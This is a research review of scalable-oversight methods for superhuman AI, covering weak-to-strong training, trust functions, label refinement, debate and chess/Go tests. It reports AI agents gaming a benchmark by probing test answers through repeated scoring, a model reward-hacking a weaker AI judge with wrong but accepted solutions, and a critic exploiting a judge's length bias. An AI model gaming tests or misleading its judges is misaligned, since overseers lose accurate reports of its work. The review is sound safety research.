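Suppose a student gives "true" a probability of 90%, but the supervisor's label is "false". If the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, the label lowers that probability only to 79%. If the supervisor is wrong 5% of the time, the probability falls to 32%, and the student should change its answer. An error model estimates the supervisor's error rate $e$, which may vary from question to question. Training then uses the corrected probabilities in place of the supervisor's labels.

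$e$ is hard to estimate without correct answers. The two models' disagreement rate gives some information about it, but only if we already know how accurate the student is. Suppose they disagree on 32% of questions and err independently.

| How often the student is right | How often the supervisor must be wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 27.5% |
| 70% | 5% |

If a student model is right 70% of the time but reports 90% confidence, and its supervisor is right 95% of the time, an error model that treats the student's confidence as its accuracy will estimate the supervisor's error rate at 27.5%. It will then favour the student's answers over the supervisor's when they disagree. The evidence would be the same if the student really were right 90% of the time and the supervisor wrong 27.5% of the time, much as the same chess moves can fit a player who is trying to win or one who is trying to lose.

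Li and Cai prove that this can happen even with unlimited unlabelled data. They construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical labels and so produce identical students. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one situation but raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. Only correct answers can show which situation applies. A few may be enough, because choosing between supervisors only requires resolving the differences between their students, but even a few may be hard to get for tasks beyond human ability.

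### An automated search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train on weak labels. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

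One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, was an error model of the kind described above. It first prompts the untrained student, in several wordings, to judge each pair of answers. It then estimates how the supervisor's error rate depends on the supervisor's confidence, the student's confidence and whether the two agree, and uses Bayes' rule to combine their judgements into probabilities. After the student has trained on these probabilities, the method re-estimates the error rates using the student's improved predictions.

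The best scores are probably too optimistic. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test influenced their choice of methods. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others worked out correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

Testing the methods on other tasks was a better check. The best method also worked for judging mathematics and computer programs. A second method worked for mathematics but failed for programs because it relied on the student's initial judgements, which were much weaker for programs.

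A harder test applied the error model to production data about which answers people find helpful, using Claude Sonnet 4. The score improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's probabilities for these answers were too close to 50% to correct many labels. If the student gives both answers a probability of exactly 50%, the formula gives $e$, so the supervisor's label stands unless the supervisor is usually wrong. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge, since they had only asked it to choose A or B without any reasoning. That is plausible, but a method for supervising superhuman systems would also have to draw out such knowledge.

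### Choosing which labels to trust

Some methods discard doubtful labels instead of correcting them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network, the trust function, to predict from a supervisor's internal state whether the supervisor's answer is correct. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the supervisor's labels on new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

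The method was tested on chess puzzles with two families of language models. One supervisor solved 6.9% of the puzzles, but so many Lichess puzzles were available that the trust function could still select 50,000 on which about 95% of the supervisor's labels were correct.

| Labels used to train the student | Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters (supervisor 6.9%) | OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (supervisor 28.5%) |
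|---|---|---|
| Random selection of the supervisor's labels | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| Correct labels | 39.9% | 54.5% |

The Qwen3 student did better with the selected labels than with correct ones. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles, since a student trained on correct solutions to the same puzzles scored 43.6%. The trust function tended to pick easier puzzles, but choosing random puzzles of the same difficulty did not help a student this large. For OLMo 2, the selected labels gave a PGR of 0.5. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a higher recovery, 76%, because they measure progress from the untrained student, which scored zero.

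That zero is misleading, because the untrained models often failed to write a valid move. With a random selection, more than nine in ten of the labels for the Qwen3 student would have been wrong, yet it learned to solve 38.1% of the puzzles. It probably knew a fair amount of chess already and mainly needed to learn how to write its answer. A system whose knowledge is harder to draw out might gain much less from such poor labels.

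Selection also made training through intermediate models more useful. Uzunoğlu and colleagues started with the smallest Qwen3 model and used each trained student to supervise a larger one. The final student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 39.1% when the chain used random labels. But the trust functions needed correct answers at each step, which people would not have for a chain that led far beyond their own ability.

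A trust function also has to be trained on tasks like those it will be used for. When it was trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and tested on others, it gave correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones about 92% of the time. When it was trained on chess puzzles instead, this fell to 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Researchers would therefore have difficulty training a trust function on games or school exams and then relying on it to score research plans.

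Using the method with people would require a different source of information, because nobody can read a person's internal state as they can a model's. One possible source is what a spectator can see, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's blunder network used to predict chess mistakes, though it was often wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave human labels to future work.

Supervisors become less reliable on unfamiliar work, as well as on difficult work. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of them, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor. Jeon and colleagues improved results on unfamiliar data by using several supervisors. The student first learns from examples on which all the supervisors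 agree, and training then adjusts the weight given to each supervisor's labels. The most accurate supervisor usually received the most weight, even though the method used no labels known to be correct. However, starting with unanimous examples gives the most influence to any mistakes that all the supervisors share.

### Labels from people

Most of these experiments used small models in place of people. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) also tested labels from people who were short of time. It studied what happens when people give a language model unreliable example answers to imitate and then unreliable comparisons to learn from.

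They first simulated this with small models as supervisors, on mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Students that imitated the supervisors' flawed answers became more accurate than the supervisors, but much less accurate than when they were trained on correct examples. The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. When the comparisons were unreliable, DPO improved the student little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

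The KL penalty was hard to set. If it was weak, the student exploited mistakes in the comparisons. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the student close to a model that had already learned to imitate errors. When the comparisons were always right, a weak penalty worked well.

Iterative label refinement uses the comparisons to improve the example answers instead. Each round has four steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
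2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it did not train on, so that it cannot simply repeat the mistakes it has memorised.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if the new one is better. At most 15% of the answers change in each round of the simulations.
4. Train a new student from scratch on the revised examples.

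Starting from scratch lets the student change a lot without inheriting the previous student's errors. Refinement improved the student more than DPO did in all four simulated settings. The comparisons were necessary, because replacing answers without asking the supervisor made performance worse.

For the human study, paid workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, spending one or two minutes on each. In other tasks, workers compared two answers in 30 to 60 seconds. The student was Llama 3 70B, and GPT-4o judged the results. Over two rounds, refinement improved the student steadily. DPO improved it slowly or, with a weaker penalty, quickly until progress stalled.

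In one example, a worker asked to explain a "random forest" described it as a forest that does not appear on maps. The model proposed the correct explanation, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, and another worker chose it. Refinement depends on workers being able to recognise right answers they would not have written themselves. The examples improve on average if workers pick the better answer more than half the time, but if they consistently mistake a certain kind of wrong answer for the right one, each round can add more answers of that kind.

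The workers' mistakes also came from rushing a task well within human ability. The results most resembled the simulations with flawed example answers but reliable comparisons, which suggests that even hurried workers found the comparisons fairly easy. People supervising a superhuman system could lack the knowledge to tell which answer is better, even with plenty of time.

In the second round, workers chose the model's answers less often. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers may no longer have been clearly better, or may have become too complex to judge in the time available. If complexity was the reason, people would have needed help comparing the answers, for example from AI systems debating them.

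## Supervision methods when human judges make mistakes

A person who cannot tell which of two answers is better may still be able to follow an argument about them. Debate and other kinds of assisted judging are meant to use this ability to supervise systems that know more than their judges. In recent experiments, debate made people more accurate, and it kept a model from learning to fool a weaker AI judge. But other kinds of assistance led people to repeat the AI's mistakes. All these experiments used questions with known answers, and there are reasons to doubt that the methods would work for research that even experts cannot judge reliably.

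### How debate works

In a debate, two copies of an AI system give different answers to a question and take turns arguing. A person reads the transcript and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Training then rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Proponents hope that telling the truth is the best way to win, because an honest opponent can expose a lie.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of someone choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no answer, so Bali wins. The person does not have to think of the passport problem or compare every feature of the two places. If the Alaska debater is good at predicting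 which objections will succeed, its choice of the passport objection is evidence that its other objections would have failed too.

For long answers, the debaters can narrow the dispute step by step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debates that follow a single branch of the argument, so that people judge only the last sub-problem. In a dispute about a million lines of code, the critic might name one function, then one line in it, leaving the person to judge only whether that line leaks a password. Judging one line is much easier than reviewing the program, but a mistake about that line would reward the wrong debater for the whole answer.

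Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. A judge who changes their mind when somebody points out a bias would become more accurate, while one who accepts anything that supports an existing belief could become less accurate. Debate might then work only with judges above some threshold of ability. They call this an intuition and do not know whether people are above the threshold.

Experiments with human debaters in 2020 revealed two ways for liars to win, according to AISI. They could use ambiguous words and change the meaning when challenged, or make a long argument whose flaw was hard to find. Cross-examination addresses the ambiguity by questioning a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which cannot adjust its answers to what has happened since. Theorists have proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate to address the long arguments, and AISI says it still needs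 to be tested with people.

### Limiting the mistakes without modelling them

Irving's 2025 proposal treats the judge as a fallible oracle, a function $H$ that takes a question and returns an answer, possibly a different one each time. He imagines a procedure $M$ that asks $H$ every relevant question and combines the answers. Running $M$ in full would take far too many steps, and debate is a way to skip most of them. For the result to be safe, $M$ has to work despite all the mistakes the judge actually makes, both random and systematic.

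Irving considers this too much to ask of $M$ and looks for protocols that need only a limit on the judge's mistakes:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[H(x) \text{ is wrong}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution of questions and $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of them that the judge gets wrong.

In the protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument holds up under every set of errors of that size. The judge's real mistakes are one such set, so her win cannot depend on them.

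For long arguments, this protection works only if Bob can replace a very small fraction of the answers. Suppose Alice claims that a program is safe because each of its 200 functions is safe. She supports the claim about each function with the same number of questions, and the majority answer decides whether that function counts as safe. If $\mu$ gives all these questions equal weight, Bob can defeat Alice's claim by replacing half the answers about one function, which is 0.25% of the total. The claim therefore survives only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25%. Asking more questions about each function does not help, because Bob can then replace more answers. For a program with 20,000 functions, the limit would be 0.0025%.

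In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai raised a similar worry about claims on a single subject. The questions relevant to one computer program are a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs, so Bob might overrule all of them. Measuring errors only on the questions that come up in the debate would prevent this, but trained debaters may steer the judge towards questions that people get wrong.

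Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$, since many of the questions have no known answer to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide more accurate answers, although this also requires knowing $\mu$, which is hard. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

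Neither method would reliably measure how often people are wrong. A better-resourced team would miss any mistakes it shares with the original judge. Adjusting $\varepsilon$ until the system is useful measures how much protection is possible before the system stops being useful. If people get 2% of the questions wrong but the system becomes useless when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5%, the developers would choose a value that is too low and could not tell this from the results.

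### Predicting where a judge will go wrong

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, argued for a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a hard task, and many of these mistakes are roughly random. Manipulation, by contrast, pushes people towards a particular wrong answer. A limit on the total number of errors does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

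One way to use a richer theory would be to add a third AI model to the debate. Developers would train it on records of human choices, such as the Psych-101 dataset behind Centaur, to predict which claims are likely to mislead the judge. The system could withhold those claims or show them with a warning and ask the judge to think again. To see where judgement fails, the judge would rate each claim separately. A standard measure from psychology is

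$$d' = z(\text{share of true claims accepted}) - z(\text{share of false claims accepted})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A judge who accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones has a $d'$ of about 1. So does a judge who accepts 98% of true claims and 84% of false ones. Both are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but one is much more trusting. A warning that makes judges more suspicious could help the trusting judge without improving anybody's $d'$.

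Predicting choices in psychology experiments is very different from spotting manipulation in a long argument. The model might also flag true claims because they are persuasive. A dishonest debater could use the same predictions to choose its lies, much as Expector used its model of weak chess players to set traps for them. The third model and Irving's protocol are both proposals that have not been tested in experiments.

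Both would need better data on human judges. Irving and Askell asked whether some people are reliably good at judging debates, whether that skill carries over to new subjects, and whether training or working in groups improves it. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested having people play every role. Experimenters would need questions whose answers they knew but the judge did not, and each question would need a plausible case for the wrong answer.

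"AI Safety via Debate" reports mixed results from informal trials. In one game, only the debaters could see a photograph of a cat or dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to one pixel. In a debate about theoretical computer science, however, a layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

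AISI's agenda also includes questions about confidence, discussion and AI assistance, such as whether training should give more weight to confident ratings and whether people tend to ignore an AI assistant or follow it uncritically. Several of these questions now have at least a partial answer.

### People judging debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general subject. For comparison, some people consulted a single AI adviser assigned to defend one answer, which was wrong half the time.

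| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debate were statistically significant. The result for single judges is still hard to interpret because their accuracy before debate was below the 50% expected from guessing. A debate that only confused them would also have raised their accuracy towards 50%, and with about 90 judges, 57.6% is not clearly above 50%. The pooled votes are better evidence that debate informed the judges, since pooling random guesses would not have produced 65% accuracy.

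Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Judges who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Discussing the question with other judges after the debate did not help, so in this experiment counting judges' separate votes was better than having them talk.

Even with these gains, the judges would have been more accurate if they had deferred to Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the true statement about 85% of the time when asked directly. Deferring to a model is poor supervision, because it provides no protection if the model is wrong or deceptive. But a method that leaves people less accurate than the model will often penalise correct answers.

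The debaters in this study argued for assigned positions and were not trained to win. The results therefore show how people respond to ordinary arguments, and a debater trained against human judges might mislead them more often. The error rates are also for whole questions, and people may make far fewer mistakes on the small questions at the end of a recursive debate. However, the rate would have to fall far below 42% to meet the limits in the 200-function example.

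### When people trust the system they are checking

In some earlier experiments, judges with AI assistance may have succeeded simply by deferring to the AI. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people sent none.

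Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. If a model is right on 70% of the questions, including 70% of those the person does not know, the two together score 82%. That is better than either scores alone, but the person corrected the model only on questions they could already answer. If the questions were so hard that the person knew none of the answers, the two together would score 70%, the same as the model.

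The message counts do not prove this explanation, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern was also absent in a task about long stories that participants did not have time to read, where they could rarely have known the answer themselves.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew that it was usually right. They saw its answer, researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgement. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

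Participants given the list of suggested questions were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Neither group did better than they would have by accepting every answer. Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. One participant who didn't understand a legal question reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others counted it as support for an answer when they found no evidence against it. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions would have helped a non-expert find GPT-4's mistakes.

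GPT-4 is now an old model, and better research questions might help. But people would have more reason to trust a more accurate model, which could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Recchia and colleagues point out that many studies, including the one by Carro and colleagues, compare debate with an adviser that is wrong half the time. They recommend comparing debate instead with an adviser that chooses its own answer and is usually right. They knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten this kind of adviser when the adviser was a leading AI model.

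### Different mistakes that are hard to combine

People can still contribute to oversight if they are right where the AI is wrong. Shi and colleagues measured how often this happens on 3,957 items from eight datasets, with tasks such as spotting deception, unsafe plans and factual errors. They collected judgements from 416 people and usually took the most common answer among three of them as the human answer.

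Without assistance, these groups of people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78.0%. People's mistakes were also less correlated with a model's (about 0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes were with each other (0.60).

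Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of assistance. One showed people three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. The other used Gemini to divide the task into smaller parts, with suggested answers that people could edit.

| Assistance | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
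| Smaller tasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

With Sonnet's suggestions, overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Even a perfect choice between the people's answer and the AI's on each question would have scored only about 72%, down from 78%. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people seldom chose the right one, although they did not know which answer Sonnet preferred. On one deception dataset, they chose it only 11% of the time.

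Dividing the task also left people little to work out for themselves. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller tasks, so people mostly reviewed its work. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, and on some datasets the assistants lacked the web search that the AI had when it answered alone. Even so, the drop was large for both kinds of assistance.

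The researchers also tried combining the judgements after collecting them, for example by taking the person's answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of assistance. Even when they used the rule that performed best on the test for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, Sonnet was more confident in the right one only 73% of the time. Agreement among people was even less informative.

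Averages like these could hide a rule that works well for one kind of task, but finding it would require correct answers. Shi and colleagues suggest either showing people evidence without the AI's verdict or asking for their opinion before they see any advice. The first approach led to better-judged trust in an earlier fact-checking study. Both would help preserve the independent judgement that makes people useful.

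### AI judges, and training against them

Training may require millions of judgements, so developers often use a weaker AI model as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this arrangement with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge received only the proposer's defence.

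The judge's score below is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
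| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. Where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the arguments without checking them. Five pairs are too few to separate these two explanations. A superhuman critic would easily know more than its judge, so the judge's willingness and ability to check the critic's objections would probably matter most. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts.

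Debate did not consistently help AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Groups of seven judges did no better than groups of three. When copies of Sonnet discussed a question, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer (26%) than a wrong one (18%). The opposite was true in groups of different models.

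None of these experiments trained the debaters to win, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a system has thousands of attempts to find its judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. It read only the solution in ordinary training, but in debate training it also read a critique by the same model that had written the solution. The model was rewarded for its critique when the judge rejected the solution.

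In ordinary training, the model's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With debate, the accuracy of both the judge and the model's solutions stayed about the same throughout training. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Its stability may matter more than the two extra points, since developers without correct answers would not know when to stop ordinary training.

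The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because long texts swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques above a limit of at most 150 words, though this also left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw. They think debaters would probably learn to exploit the judge without some such restriction.

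The word limit is a small example of modelling the judge, since it corrects for one known bias. That bias was easy to notice because the critic was winning nearly all the time. A trick that worked only on the hardest questions would be much harder to notice, and with human judges and no answer key, developers might never discover it.

### Research that nobody can mark

One plan for aligning superhuman AI is to have AI agents carry out the alignment research, with each generation helping to establish that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. The agents would have to make judgements that lack clear criteria and that people get systematically wrong, such as how much an honesty test reveals about a more capable model. Training the agents on human approval would then teach them to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

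Scientists often correct such mistakes through further work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Separate studies can also share an assumption, so that they all fail together. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. It passes ten tests, each of which a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes a third of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about one in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, and a dangerous model would then always pass,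 the chance is about one in 11. Passing a hundred more tests that rest on the same assumption would hardly lower it.

Every study in this example could be accurate, and a judge could answer every question about each one correctly. The mistake comes from combining the studies as if they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues say that most existing oversight methods make it easy to combine the answers to smaller questions, as in a logical proof where each step is either valid or not. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another, sometimes in ways that nobody has noticed.

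Debate's supporters have a partial answer. A good critic could point out that all ten tests share an assumption, and the judge would then need to consider only that assumption. Irving's limit on human error also allows the judge's mistakes to be correlated, because Bob can choose a set of related questions to overrule. Both replies help only if a debater notices the shared assumption and the judge has some idea how likely it is to be false. For the second reply to work, Irving's limit would have to be very high if Bob is to overrule every answer that depends on an assumption behind the whole assessment.

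Irving helped write both the debate safety case and the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so this is more a disagreement over how far debate extends than a dispute between rival camps. The safety case mainly concerns situations where a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster, so it is enough for the system to behave well on average. Deciding whether to release a dangerous model is different, because a single wrong decision may cause a disaster.

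The experiments support parts of the pessimistic argument. In Kenton and colleagues' study, ordinary training produced mistakes that the judge accepted, and Shi and colleagues found that two AI models' errors were more alike than a model's and a person's. But debate prevented much of the damage in the mathematics experiment, so training against a fallible judge need not make the judge useless. It is unknown whether debate would prevent similar damage to research judgements, because mathematics problems have definite answers and do not require anyone to weigh related evidence.

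Bowkis and colleagues suggest tests that are closer to the real problem. Non-experts could use AI assistance to judge work that experts can mark, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, but they would have to combine several related pieces of evidence. Researchers could also give agents the records of finished projects whose results are too recent to be in the agents' training data, or have one team hide errors in a collection of papers for another to find. These tests could show that a method fails with ordinary research. A success would be harder to interpret, because people already know how to check the results of these tests, while a superhuman system's research might depend on arguments that no person could follow.

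## What tests in games can and cannot show

Machines play chess and Go far better than people do, and other machines can grade their moves, which comes close to having an answer key. Nobody has one for research that is beyond human ability. Experiments in these games show that people can catch some of a superhuman system's mistakes, learn from its play and benefit from advice fitted to their weaknesses. Researchers have not yet used the games to test whether a model of human error stays accurate once training rewards a stronger system for exploiting those errors.

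### Why chess and Go are useful

Records of online games include the players' ratings, so researchers can fit a model of mistakes to players at one skill level and test it on players at another. Few professions allow this, because people such as doctors and lawyers have no comparable ratings.

The gap between people and machines is also large and measurable. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing itself, reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, the best human player could expect to score about one point in 1,600 games against it. This estimate is an extrapolation, because AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from games against other programs.

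Chess has exact answers for some positions. Endgame tables list the result, under perfect play, of every position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. Programmers built them by working backwards from final positions such as checkmate. Nobody has solved the rest of chess, according to *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), so researchers rely on engines' estimates there.

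An engine's evaluation also assumes that both sides will keep playing almost perfectly. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that this assumption often makes the evaluation less useful to people, who may not find the exact moves that make a position good. The best move for an engine can therefore be bad advice for a beginner, so a test's designers have to specify whether they are measuring a move's strength under near-perfect play or its usefulness to the person playing.

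### Finding mistakes without an answer key

People can sometimes prove that a superhuman system is wrong without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests chess engines on positions that must have the same value. For example, rotating the board does not change the value of a position without pawns or castling rights. If an engine evaluates the original and rotated positions differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, though the check does not show which.

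For two inputs $x$ and $y$, the general form of such a check is

$$\text{if } R(x, y) \text{ holds, then } S\big(f(x), f(y)\big) \text{ should hold too}$$

where $f$ is the system, $R$ is a relation between the inputs that people can verify, and $S$ is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers. Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to Leela, whose evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

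| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions tested | Changed by more than 0.25 | Changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

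Large failures were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Black played the move Leela recommended, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions made Leela stronger but reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also used an algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's evaluations more inconsistent. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Even a superhuman system can therefore perform much better on ordinary positions than on positions found by searching for failures.

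These checks need no model of human error, only a rule that people are sure of. But consistent answers can still be wrong. An engine that gave every position a value of 0 would pass all four checks. An engine that misjudged a position in the same way at every rotation of the board would pass the rotation check.

Correcting one kind of inconsistency may also leave others in place. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4, now a very old model, to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large contradictions between its two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases. Contradictions between its answers to differently worded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each rise amounts to only about five cases, so the instruction may not have made these other inconsistencies worse, but it did not reduce them.

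### When people learn from the system

Models of human decisions usually treat people's abilities as fixed, although people can learn from a stronger system. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero that are missing from human chess. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal state that distinguished the continuations it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that matched AlphaZero's games better than human games.

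Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first attempted puzzles based on these patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, without verbal explanation, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and 24 of 51 afterwards. Each grandmaster improved by one to five puzzles. Performance rose on eight of the 13 patterns, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

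This is promising, but the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, and a comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule it out. The study also counted whatever AlphaZero played as the correct answer, so a grandmaster who learned to copy one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have scored as improved. The study therefore shows that people can learn to agree with a superhuman system, but not that they can learn to supervise it.

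Some of what a strong system has learned may be hard to express in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy from its deeper ones. Lang and Forré propose finding the features people care about in a capable model's internal state, and these results suggest that success may depend on which layers researchers examine.

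The evidence from Go is much larger in scale. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move KataGo rated highest. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and strong programs became available.

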